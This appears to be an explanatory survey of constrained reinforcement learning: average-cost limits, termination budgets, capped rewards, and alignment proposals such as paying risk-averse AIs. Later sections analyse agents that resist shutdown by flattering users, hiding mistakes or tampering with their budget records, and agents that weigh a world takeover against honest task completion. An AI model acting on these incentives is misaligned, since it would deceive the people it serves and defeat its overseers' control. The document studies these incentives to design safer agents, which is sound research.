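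Haviv's solution was a constraint that must hold in every run. No policy can meet it in his example, because the agent may land in region 1 whatever it plans, and region 1 alone exceeds the limit. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences of decisions the agent controls. With separate limits for regions 2 and 3, and none for region 1, the agent chooses region 3 whether it plans from the start or from y. The designer must therefore work out in advance which harms the agent can influence. The problem of plans that break limits midway also affects agents that must reach a target while keeping the chance of entering an unsafe area low. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) deals with that case by recasting it as a zero-sum game.

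Looking only at the average can be reasonable. An operator with a thousand rovers and a fixed repair budget should prefer the plan that always takes tunnel A, because the fleet earns 12,000 instead of 10,000 with the same expected wheel damage, and it doesn't matter which rovers need repairs. This argument is much weaker if the limit is on injuries to people working in the tunnels, because a worker in a tunnel that is probably dangerous does not benefit from the low risk to workers elsewhere.

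### The same averaging in language-model training

Developers have used the same kind of constraint to train language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) is a training method that aims to make a model as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. It limits the expected cost of responses because it is difficult to guarantee that every possible response is safe. Very safe responses can therefore offset unsafe ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one very safe response with a cost of −10 and one unsafe response with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero.

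Negative costs make this worse than in the cave. The rover can only divide a fixed allowance of 5 among its branches, while a language model can offset the cost of unsafe answers by making safe answers even safer. Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average-cost constraint didn't make it safer.

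Their own method counts costs above zero and gives no credit for costs below it. They compared it with *Safe RLHF* on two small open models:

| Model and method | Average cost (limit 0) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, average-cost constraint | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B, no credit for negative costs | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, average-cost constraint | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, no credit for negative costs | −12.43 | 91.5% |

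With the average-cost constraint, the Llama model was well within its limit, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. The new method also lowered the average cost, considerably for Llama, so part of its advantage may come from stronger pressure toward safety in general. The Alpaca comparison is more informative because the averages are closer. When GPT-4 judged the Alpaca responses instead, it rated 72% safe under the new method and 51% under *Safe RLHF*.

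### A limit that applies after every history

To repair the constraint for agents that act over many steps, Ho and colleagues apply it again after every history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that the agent's policy could produce. The agent starts with an allowance equal to the limit d, and the allowance changes after each step:

d₀ = d,  dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − expected cost of step t) ÷ γ

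The discount factor γ is the weight of a cost one step later relative to the same cost now. If γ is 1, the allowance falls by the expected cost of each step. If γ is 0.9, an unused allowance of 5 grows to about 5.56 after one step, because later costs count for less. Whatever has happened so far, the expected future cost of the agent's plan must not exceed the current allowance.

After a bad reading, the rover still has an allowance of 5 because it has not incurred any cost yet. Tunnel A has an expected cost of 8, so the rover can't enter it. The best plan is now to commit to tunnel B from the start, which reduces the reward from 12 to 10. The expected damage is 5 under both plans, so in this example the repair does not reduce average harm. It only stops the rover from going ahead when it already knows the expected cost is too high.

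Keeping track of an allowance is not enough by itself. Chow and Pavone also make the allowance part of the agent's state, but they let it differ between branches as long as the average meets the original limit. They apply this to the lottery with a 10% chance of winning and a 30% limit on the probability of bankruptcy, and report that the agent should save whether it wins or loses. But by their own figures, squandering the money after a win is better and still within the limit, because the probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. The agent would follow this plan consistently from start to finish, but would still be certain to go bankrupt after a win. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the allowance depends only on costs along the agent's own history, so allowance left unused in a lucky branch cannot be used in an unlucky one.

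Their constraint still limits expected cost, based on what the agent believes. After a clear reading, it would let the rover enter tunnel A at an expected cost of 2, although one in five tunnels with that reading is rocky and carries the full cost of 10. Ho and colleagues chose this compromise because a worst-case constraint would be too restrictive for an agent that is never certain of its surroundings.

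They prove several results about the new problem:

- If any policy meets the constraint, at least one of the best policies never chooses at random. When an agent randomizes between two actions, each action has to satisfy the constraint by itself, so the agent can simply take the better one.
- Bellman's principle holds again once the allowance is part of the state. What the agent should do next depends on its beliefs about the world and its remaining allowance, and not on what it would have done in other branches.
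- Repeatedly applying Bellman's equation leads to the best achievable reward, provided that the starting estimates correctly identify the situations from which the agent can still meet the constraint.

Ruling out randomization can greatly reduce what the agent earns. In the earlier two-state example, a move that costs 1 was available in only three-quarters of runs, so the best policy under an average limit of 0.25 was to make that move in a third of those runs. Under the new constraint, the agent can never make the move, because the move alone would exceed the allowance, and the agent therefore earns nothing.

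### What the repair costs in reward

Ho and colleagues built a planning algorithm, ARCS, that explores possible histories and discards those from which even the most cautious policy would exceed the allowance. If ARCS finishes, its policy stays within the allowance and earns close to the best possible reward, but on some problems it may never finish.

They compared it with a planner that applies the limit only to the average, and with a version of that planner that replans at every step. The tasks included the cave and a larger cave with three tunnels. In Tiger, the agent uses 1 unit of a limited resource each time it listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. In RockSample, a rover on a grid looks for valuable rocks. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the remaining allowance fell below zero.

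| Task | Limit | Average limit | Average limit with replanning | Limit after every history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 5 | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | 3 | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 1 | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 1 | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 1 | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
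| Three tunnels | 1 | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

ARCS had no violations in any of these tasks. Outside Tiger, where all the rewards were negative, it earned between 2% and 39% less reward than the average-limit planner. Replanning eliminated violations only in the simple cave, and in the smallest RockSample task it led to more violations and much less reward.

In the three-tunnel task, the tunnel with the largest reward had an 80% chance of containing rocks. The average-limit planner took it 51% of the time even after observing rocks, while ARCS never took it.

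The violation rates are weaker evidence against the average-limit planner than they seem, because they measure compliance with the new constraint, which that planner was not designed to meet. Its average costs were at or below the original limits, apart from small excesses that could be due to chance. ARCS had a much lower average cost only in the three-tunnel task, where it fell from 1.01 to 0.44. In the smallest RockSample task, both methods had an average cost of about 0.5.

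Some of the lost reward may be due to the algorithm rather than the constraint. With the limit raised to 1,000, too high to have any effect, ARCS found a policy worth 14.9 on the seven-rock task in five minutes, while a standard planner with no constraint found one worth 23.9. The results show that an agent can avoid these violations, but they probably overstate how much reward it must give up to do so.

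Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, change the penalty for harm instead of the limit. They found that a single penalty for the whole problem could lead a planner to make shortsighted choices. Letting the penalty depend on the agent's history gave safer outcomes in a toy example and two large problems.

### Starting each stage with a fresh limit

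Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also apply a limit after every reachable history, but their limit depends on the agent's current state, not on the costs it has already incurred. For example, a robot that enters a crowded corridor has to keep its expected future collisions below that corridor's threshold, however many collisions it has already had. The designer can set a looser threshold where some harm is unavoidable, such as in region 1 of Haviv's example.

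An agent under these rules may need to remember which states it has been in. In one example, an agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where it can take an action that earns 1 and costs 1. The cost limit is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other states. An agent that considers only its current state can never take the action, because doing so would break the limit in runs that began in state 1. If the agent remembers its starting state, it can take the action whenever it began in state 2.

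Memory also makes the problem easier to solve, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy that doesn't use memory is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. With memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, though the policy may exceed each limit by a small amount that the designer chooses. For each state, the algorithm computes the achievable combinations of future reward and future cost. The agent keeps one such combination as its target and updates it after each step, so it doesn't need to store its whole history.

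The two repairs differ in whether past harm restricts what the agent may do next. Ho and colleagues' constraint limits an agent that has used up its allowance to actions with no expected cost, and if there are none, no policy satisfies the constraint. Gan and Mandal's constraint always gives the agent the full threshold for its current state, however much harm it has already caused. It also still allows some averaging over the agent's own random choices. In the two-state example, if the state with the costly move had a threshold of 0.25, an agent there could make that move one time in four, even though the move costs four times the threshold.

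## Budgets that end the run when they are used up

An operator can also give an agent a budget and switch the agent off when the budget runs out. Unlike a limit on average cost, this rule applies within each run. It also prevents the agent from taking any later steps, whereas an agent that reaches the cap on a penalty can keep acting and do more harm without further penalty. But the agent's last action can do far more damage than the remaining budget covers, and the agent's score may never include the excess.

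The multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model that grew out of problems such as medical trials. An agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown, random payoffs, such as two medicines, and has to learn which is better while using them. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) adds a rule that ends the trial as soon as the total payoff falls to −B, a threshold that an ethics committee might set in advance.

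In an ordinary bandit, the agent can use the early rounds to test every option. Under this rule, a few early failures end the trial, so from the start the agent has to favor whatever looks good. Failures can still end the trial even if the agent already knows the best option. Suppose the better medicine works for 60% of patients, a success adds 1, a failure subtracts 1, and B is 5. A trial that uses only this medicine has a 1% chance of ending after five patients and a 13% chance of ending eventually. Riou and colleagues prove that no learning method can keep its losses relative to the best option small in every problem of this kind.

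### An account that closes at zero

Jarne Ornia and colleagues extend this model to AI agents that already know the odds. Each reward R adds to the budget b if it is positive and reduces it if it is negative, and the agent stops for good when b reaches zero. Because the budget can't go below zero, the reward that counts for the agent at each step is

max(−b, R)

If an agent with 10 left in its budget causes a loss of 100, the run ends and only 10 of that loss is recorded. The remaining budget works like a cap on the penalty for the agent's next action.

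The agent's expected total reward from a budget of b is then the sum of two terms:

value(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ Pr(b′) × value(b′), over all next budgets b′ above zero

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the first term limited liability, after the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. It favors risk because it cuts off the worst losses and leaves the gains intact. The second term concerns survival and favors caution, because an agent that runs out of budget earns nothing afterward. The designer asked only for the highest expected reward, so any preference for risk or safety comes from the stopping rule.

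### The last reply in a conversation

Their main example is an AI assistant helping a person with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation when it runs out. A satisfied reaction is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has one reply left and a budget of 10.

| Reply | Possible reactions | True expected reward | Expected reward the agent counts |
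|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme, very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has a true expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the extreme answer has one of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. But with only 10 in the account, losses of 20 and 100 both count as 10. The expected reward then rises to 9 − 1 = 8 for the moderate answer and 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 for the extreme answer, so the agent picks the extreme answer.

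A larger budget would prevent this. With one reply left and a budget b of up to 100, the extreme answer scores 9.5 − 0.05b, which beats the moderate answer when b is below 50. An operator who cuts the budget from 60 to 10 as a precaution would therefore make the agent switch from the moderate answer to the extreme one.

### How the choice changes with budget and time

The longer the conversation has left to run, the more future reward the agent loses if it ends early. At a budget of 10, the extreme answer earns 8 more than asking for detail, but it has a 5% chance of ending the conversation and losing all future reward. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent gives up the extreme answer only above a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 remaining replies. If future reward didn't depend on the budget, asking would become the better choice once that reward exceeded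 8 ÷ 0.05 = 160, or about 23 replies at 7 each. The actual threshold is much higher because a satisfied reaction adds 10 to the budget and a neutral one only 1, and a bigger budget is useful later. With a long horizon and a low budget, the agent keeps asking for more detail to build up the person's trust, then moves on to moderate answers once its budget is comfortably above 20.

They prove four general results about such agents. If the budget is large enough, the agent picks the action with the highest true expected reward. It needs less budget for this as the run nears its end. For the assistant, 100 per remaining reply is always enough, because that covers the worst possible series of losses.

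At low budgets, the agent picks the action most likely to get it through the next step if

survival advantage ≥ (immediate reward given up + spread in future value) ÷ best future value

The survival advantage is the difference in the probability of getting through the step, and the spread is the gap in future value between the best and worst budgets the agent might have next. A longer horizon raises the best future value, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect the spread to grow more slowly than that value, so that with a long enough horizon even a tiny survival advantage determines the agent's choice. They offer this as an intuition, and it depends on the agent being able to recover from a low budget within a few steps.

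Another theorem compares plans for the whole remaining run. An agent that runs out has recorded a loss of exactly b, whatever damage it did, so its expected return is

P × (average return if it survives) − (1 − P) × b

where P is the probability of surviving to the end. The safest plan is best when its advantage in P, multiplied by b, is at least as large as what it gives up in the first term.

The last theorem covers low budgets near the end of a run, where the agent picks the action with the largest expected gain and ignores how bad the losses are. On the final step, the theorem applies if that action's expected gain exceeds that of any other action by at least the budget, b. The extreme answer has an expected gain of 9.5 and the moderate one 9, so the theorem guarantees the extreme answer only for budgets up to 0.5. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the direct calculation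 above shows that the agent picks the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

### Simulations and a small test on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also compared the reward the agent expects with the expected reward from always taking the action with the highest true average, without a budget. For the assistant, the agent's figure is higher at low budgets and short horizons, but only because it leaves out part of the agent's losses. At longer horizons it is lower, because the agent gives up reward to stay in the conversation. The difference approaches zero as the budget grows. They found a similar pattern in a randomly generated problem with ten actions, each with four possible outcomes between −20 and 20.

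Their third problem is a choice between a certain $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. The flip gains nothing on average, but an agent with $1 and three rounds left should still flip first, because it can lose only $1. Its expected final budget is $6.88 if it starts with the flip and $6.50 if it starts with the certain dollar. With ten rounds left, it should take the dollar first. The certain dollar is both the safest choice and the best on average, so in this problem the stopping rule can make the agent reckless but never too cautious.

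They gave the coin problem to five language models. The three that could reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flip with three rounds left and the certain dollar with ten rounds left. When prompted to answer quickly, they chose the dollar in the three-round game too. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, had no extended reasoning and chose the dollar in both games.

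Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative test with no statistical weight. The prompt also left unclear whether a player who loses $10 with $1 in hand still owes the other $9, and the flip is the right choice only if that debt disappears. GPT-4o counted the full loss, which makes the certain dollar correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the loss as $1 in the three-round game but as $10 in the ten-round game, so its change of choice doesn't show that it understood the effect of the horizon.

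### When somebody else pays the rest

If the very dissatisfied person closes the chat and nothing else happens, the principal (the person or company the agent acts for) may also lose no more than 10. The extreme answer is then the right choice for both. The agent and the principal are misaligned when the damage continues after the run ends. The agent counts only the first 10 of the loss, and the principal bears the other 90. At a probability of 5%, the uncounted 90 is an expected loss of 4.5, so the agent values the extreme answer at 9 when its true value is 4.5.

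Over a thousand such conversations, the agents' accounts would total about 9,000, but the principal would get about 4,500, and about 50 people would be very dissatisfied. Moderate answers would have earned the principal 7,000. Firms whose assets are worth less than the damage they could cause have a similar incentive.

The gap depends on how far a single loss can exceed the remaining budget. In the medical trial model, no payoff is below −1, so the last patient can push the total less than 1 past the threshold. A run may also slightly exceed its token cap before it ends, but this rarely leaves anyone with a large debt. The danger arises when an agent has little budget left and can still take an action that could do great damage.

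A bigger penalty for the bad outcome has no effect here. If a very dissatisfied reaction counted as −1,000 instead of −100, an agent with 10 left would still record a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore suggest raising the reward for safer outcomes. They prove that a designer can always steer the agent away from an outcome this way if another action shares no possible outcomes with the action to be avoided. For the assistant, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction makes asking for detail the best final reply.

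They add that without the option to ask for detail, no change in rewards could rule out a very dissatisfied reaction at low budgets. This is not strictly true, because only the moderate answer can produce a merely dissatisfied person, so a large enough reward for that reaction would make the agent choose the moderate answer. But few designers would want to reward an agent for dissatisfying users, so the claim still holds in practice.

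The bonus for neutral reactions also has a drawback, because it replaces an answer worth 4.5 to the principal on average with a question worth 1. That makes sense only if the principal considers a very dissatisfied person much worse than −100 or unacceptable at any probability.

The other remedy is for agents that plan over a shorter period than the principal cares about. It gives the agent a longer horizon, which makes survival more valuable. The number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of the future divided by the difference in survival probability. For the assistant, this takes more than a hundred replies, and it then tends to ask for detail when a moderate answer would serve the person better. A longer horizon also can't help if the conversation is about to end.

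*Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) uses the same clipped budget but adds an aversion to ruin, weighted by λ, so running out can count for more than the lost budget alone. However, a fixed penalty for running out would not correct the assistant's choice, because the penalty is the same for a loss of 20 as for a loss of 100. At a budget of 10, the moderate answer ends the conversation 10% of the time and the extreme answer 5% of the time, so the penalty counts more heavily against the moderate answer. The assistant gives the extreme answer if the penalty is below 160 and asks for detail if it is above 160, but it never gives the moderate answer. Ending the run but still subtracting the whole final loss from the score would restore the true values of 1, 7 and 4.5. To do this, the designer would have to measure the whole loss, including any part that appears after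 the run has ended.

### Why the agent has to know how much is left

In the assistant example, rewards and losses go through the same account. Many budgets instead track a separate cost, such as the energy a robot uses. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies runs that end after a fixed number of steps or as soon as total cost exceeds the budget, whichever comes first. It uses two small decision problems to show how this stopping rule differs from a limit on average cost.

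In the first example, the budget is 0.5 and the agent has two options. One costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The other costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8 if the run continues. Under an average-cost constraint, the agent could choose the second option, since its expected cost is 0.5, and its reward would count as 0.8. But when the cost is 1, the run ends before the agent collects the reward, so the expected reward is only 0.4 and the agent should choose the first option.

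The second problem shows why the agent's choice has to depend on its remaining budget. An opening move uses up some of the budget of 0.5, and the agent then chooses between a free action that leads to a reward of 0.5 and an action that costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 1. In the printed version, the opening move costs 0 or 1, but a cost of 1 would already end the run. The example works if the opening move costs 0 or 0.5 with equal probability:

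| Budget left | Free action | Action that costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0, because the run ends |

An agent that ignores its budget earns 0.5 on average, whether it always takes the same action or mixes the two. An agent that knows its budget earns 0.75 on average by taking the action that uses budget when it has enough and the action that uses none when it doesn't. The agent's surroundings are the same whether or not it has enough budget, so a policy that depends only on its surroundings cannot be optimal.

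Adding the remaining budget to the state makes the problem larger. Chen and colleagues show that the agent can still learn efficiently, because an action's cost doesn't depend on the remaining budget, so what the agent learns about costs at one budget level applies to all of them. Computing the best policy is harder, because the work grows exponentially with the number of separate budgets.

A strict cutoff also makes the best policy very sensitive to small changes. Chen and colleagues describe an agent with budget b and three actions that use slightly less than b, exactly b and slightly more than b, and give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. A tiny increase in the budget doubles the reward the agent can get, and a tiny decrease reduces it to zero. Among other solutions, they propose replacing the cutoff with a loss proportional to the overspend, which would also continue to penalize additional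 harm after the budget is used up.

Their formula for the agent's value has a gap that works like limited liability. An agent with any budget left receives the full reward for its next action, even if that action's cost ends the run. On the last step the agent has no future reward to lose, so it should choose the action with the highest reward, whatever the cost.

### Is it enough to stop the agent?

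The best argument for ending the run is that a stopped agent can do no further harm. In a medical trial, this protects patients, since each additional person given a bad treatment risks side effects and misses the chance of a better one. It would also limit the harm from the delivery agent that caused 200 units under a capped penalty. If its run ended at three units, it could cause at most 22, by starting a reckless job with two units already on its record. However, the threat of being stopped would no longer deter it on its last job.

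Ending runs early also helps with training. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that an ideal policy never breaks the limit, so an agent doesn't need to learn how to continue after a breach. They prove that in simple problems with no randomness, early termination reduces the reward an agent can lose while learning. If 40 of 100 states are off limits, the worst-case loss is at least 1.6 times as high without early termination. But an agent whose runs keep ending early sees only a small part of its surroundings, so they added a component that helps it generalize to unfamiliar states. They reported faster learning and better final performance than earlier methods on mazes, simulated robots and Safety Gym tasks.

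However, under their main theorem, the best policy with early termination matches the best policy for the original constrained problem only if the reward for termination is low enough. If that reward is too high, stopping the agent can give it a reason to cause harm. In a small example from *ROSARL* (2023), when the penalty for ending in an unsafe state is 1, the best policy goes there on purpose because this ends the run and avoids further time in an intermediate state. With any penalty above 2, the best policy takes the safe route.

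In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), the penalty continues after the failure. An unsafe state becomes a trap in which the agent receives −C at every later step, and the paper shows how large C has to be for safe actions always to score higher. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step counts 1% less than the one before, and an unsafe action leads to the trap within ten steps. The agent could gain at most about 9.6 before the trap and would lose about 90 × C in it, so any C above 0.11 is enough. This works if a safe action is always available. Like the fixed penalty for running out, this penalty is the same for small and large disasters unless C depends on the damage.

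A threat of termination also gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped. An assistant with 200 replies left, worth about 7 each, stands to lose up to 1,400 if the person leaves. In the example, it can only protect itself by asking harmless questions. An agent with more options might flatter the person, hide a mistake or tamper with the record of its remaining budget. Each of these would keep it running without making it safer.

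The strength of this incentive depends partly on where zero falls on the reward scale, which is an arbitrary choice. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyzes an idealized agent that plans perfectly and for which death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. The agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks death if they are always negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change the best policy in a run of fixed length, but if the run can end early, it can change whether the agent avoids being stopped or seeks it.

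A designer could therefore weaken the incentive to resist by lowering all the rewards until continuing is worth about as much as stopping, but this would also weaken the agent's incentive not to use up its budget. An agent that has nearly used up its budget would then have little reason to hold back, unless it is also penalized for the harm itself.

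## Capped reward and limited impact in alignment proposals

Another way to restrain an agent is to limit what it can gain. An agent has less reason to resist a shutdown, or to damage things on the way to its goal, if the extra reward from doing so would not count. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have proposed several such agents, as well as agents that may pursue any goal as long as they don't change the world much.

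Capped reward and limited impact both respond to the worry that an agent's score leaves out things people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market, with a score that ignores whether it causes a crash. According to *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, researchers would like an AI that has to paint one car pink to paint the car and stop, without filling galaxies with pink cars or continuing to work for tiny gains in its score.

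### Where the ceiling applies

The ten-job delivery agent from the earlier example earns 60 for a careful job (no harm), 100 for a fast one (1 unit of harm) or 105 for a reckless one (20 units). It loses 50 per unit of harm. The designer adds a ceiling of 500, which can apply to reward minus penalties, min(R − 50H, 500), or to reward alone, min(R, 500) − 50H.

| Ten jobs | Units of harm | Score with no ceiling | Ceiling on reward minus penalties | Ceiling on reward alone |
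|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 0 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| All fast | 10 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| All reckless | 200 | −8,950 | −8,950 | −9,500 |

When the ceiling applies to reward minus penalties, careful and fast driving score the same. The careful plan would score 100 above the ceiling, and the agent can use up this surplus by causing harm without lowering its final score. The surplus grows with the length of the run. Over a hundred jobs, careful driving would score 6,000 without a ceiling. If the agent drove recklessly on five of those jobs, it would cause 100 units of harm and its score before the ceiling would fall to 1,225, but it would still receive the same 500.

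A capped penalty can make the agent prefer the reckless route, whereas this ceiling only makes it indifferent. Anything else can then settle the choice, such as a slight preference for finishing early left over from training. Uncertainty gives the agent some reason to be careful. If there is a 20% chance that an accident adds one unit of harm at the end of the run, the careful plan still scores 500 and the fast one averages 490. The agent therefore has reason to keep a margin against accidents, but harm that leaves this margin intact still doesn't lower its score.

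When the ceiling covers reward alone, each unit of harm always lowers the score by 50, because surplus reward can't offset it. This ceiling can also make up for a penalty that is too low. With a penalty of 30 per unit and no ceiling, ten fast jobs score 700 and ten careful ones score 600. With the ceiling, nine careful jobs earn the full 500, while five fast jobs earn it but lose 150 in penalties. Any penalty above zero then makes careful work score higher, provided the agent has time to reach the ceiling that way. In a run of only five jobs, careful driving scores 300 and fast driving 350, so the agent drives fast. The ceiling also leaves a careful agent with no reason to make the tenth delivery.

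### The pursuit of certainty

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate a general problem with ceilings. A broomstick has to fill a cauldron. Its utility, the number it tries to maximize, is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by a set time and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can't be completely sure that it is, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. Since the broomstick maximizes *expected* utility and another bucket makes success very slightly more likely, it keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

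The gain from each further precaution is tiny. If the delivery agent is 99.99% sure that it has earned its 500, complete certainty would add only 0.05 to its expected reward. If a penalty of 50 per unit of harm is subtracted from the capped reward, the agent would not cause even a hundredth of a unit of harm to gain that 0.05. The broomstick floods the workshop because its utility includes no penalty for water damage. However, a penalty covers only the harms that a designer has thought to measure, and the reason for wanting a ceiling was that designers leave things out.

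A common reply is that drastic plans are risky, and a bounded agent has little to gain from them. An agent that wants as many stamps as possible might accept a 1% chance of taking over the world, because the prize is so large. An agent that wants only a hundred stamps and is 99.99% sure it has them would do worse with a takeover that succeeds 99.9% of the time, if failure would cost it the stamps. It attempts the takeover only if

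chance that the takeover succeeds > chance of reaching the bound by ordinary means

Greater intelligence may raise a capped agent's chances of success with both the ordinary plan and a takeover, so it doesn't necessarily make the agent more dangerous. But the argument depends on the ordinary plan working well. An agent with only a 10% chance of getting its stamps honestly would prefer a takeover with a 50% chance of success. The argument also doesn't apply to excessive actions that carry no risk for the agent, such as adding another bucket of water.

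### Agents that developers can afford to pay

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, builds a proposal on the same inequality. Suppose an AI turns out to have goals its developers never intended. The developers could pay it to cooperate, but if it values resources in proportion to their amount, a 50% chance of seizing the universe is worth half the universe to it. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before, ideally according to

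u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth, and α sets how quickly the utility of each extra dollar falls as wealth grows. Utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100.

In the main example, rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay what they promise. It cooperates if 0.51 × u(payment) is more than 0.5, which requires a payment of about $394. If α were ten thousand times smaller, the required payment would still be only about $3.94 million. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would want about 98% of everything it could seize.

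The proposal to pay risk-averse AIs for cooperating fails if the AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of being paid, which Forethought expects of extremely powerful systems. An extremely risk-averse AI might also steal a small amount because the larger payment for cooperating is less certain. For example, an AI might have to choose between a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. It cooperates if its risk-aversion parameter, α, is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07.

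Because utility keeps rising with wealth, a fine always makes the AI worse off, and it would never accept a $20 fine for a $10 gain, however rich it was. But Forethought expects real AIs to care about other things besides wealth, and compared with those, fines matter less as the AI gets richer. With α at 0.01, losing $10 reduces utility over 400 million times less for an AI with $2,000 than for one with $10. Fines would therefore have almost no effect on what a rich AI of this kind does for reasons other than wealth.

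Early experiments suggest that developers can train risk aversion into language models, though not reliably. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small open model on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option, labeled "Cooperate", 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on example answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity to 39%. Even the best of these results is too low for a dependable failsafe, since the model still failed to cooperate about 30% of the time. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a written description of the desired character instead of labeled examples, which worked at least as well as the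 methods it was compared with. This training also changed other behavior relevant to safety, so developers can't assume that it affects only attitudes to risk.

One critic argues that the proposal conflicts with having reasonable goals because, for instance, an AI that helps coordinate a worldwide slowdown in AI development can't be indifferent to large amounts of resources. The critic still considers the proposal a possible backup for AIs that are probably misaligned but have less than about an 80% chance of taking over.

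### Satisfying preferences that cost little

Developers may be able to satisfy some of an AI's unintended preferences with few resources and no special training. For example, an AI might want a high score from its grader and not care what happens afterward. One recent proposal is that developers should give it the score. In the proposal's example, an AI would not risk a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. The developers give it a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. They can compute the training update for that reward without deploying the updated model.

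The AI then has little to gain from cheating and something to lose. Like the stamp collector, it should attempt a takeover only if it thinks success is more likely than continued payment. The main hoped-for benefit is that the AI will also do better work on tasks that people can't check, because an AI that already has most of what it wants is less tempted to cheat.

There are several ways this could go wrong:

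- The AI may have other, more ambitious goals. If cheap preferences account for 90% of its motivation and a desire for power for the other 10%, satisfying the cheap ones leaves the desire for power with more influence over what it does. The fear of losing the payments would still hold it back to some extent.
- It may work less hard. An AI that already has most of what it wants might give up when its code fails a test for the tenth time.
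- It may not believe that the developers will pay, or may hide what it wants. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own.

Losing the payment also works like a capped penalty within each task. An AI that knows it has been caught and has lost the whole payment can't lose it again by doing more damage on the same task. Paying separately for each task limits this problem because the AI still has the next payment to lose, unless it expects to be shut down.

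### Satisficers and target values

Designers can also try to remove the drive for certainty by changing how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the broomstick can fill the cauldron, be reasonably sure that it is full, and stop. But flooding the workshop also passes the threshold, and the rule doesn't rank one plan above the other.

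An agent's behavior depends on whether the threshold applies to utility or to its expected value. Suppose the target is nine paperclips, and a gamble offers a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the gamble is good enough for an agent that only needs an *expected* total of nine. An agent that values no paperclip beyond the ninth would consider the gamble almost worthless, but once it had nine paperclips, it would keep counting them to make sure.

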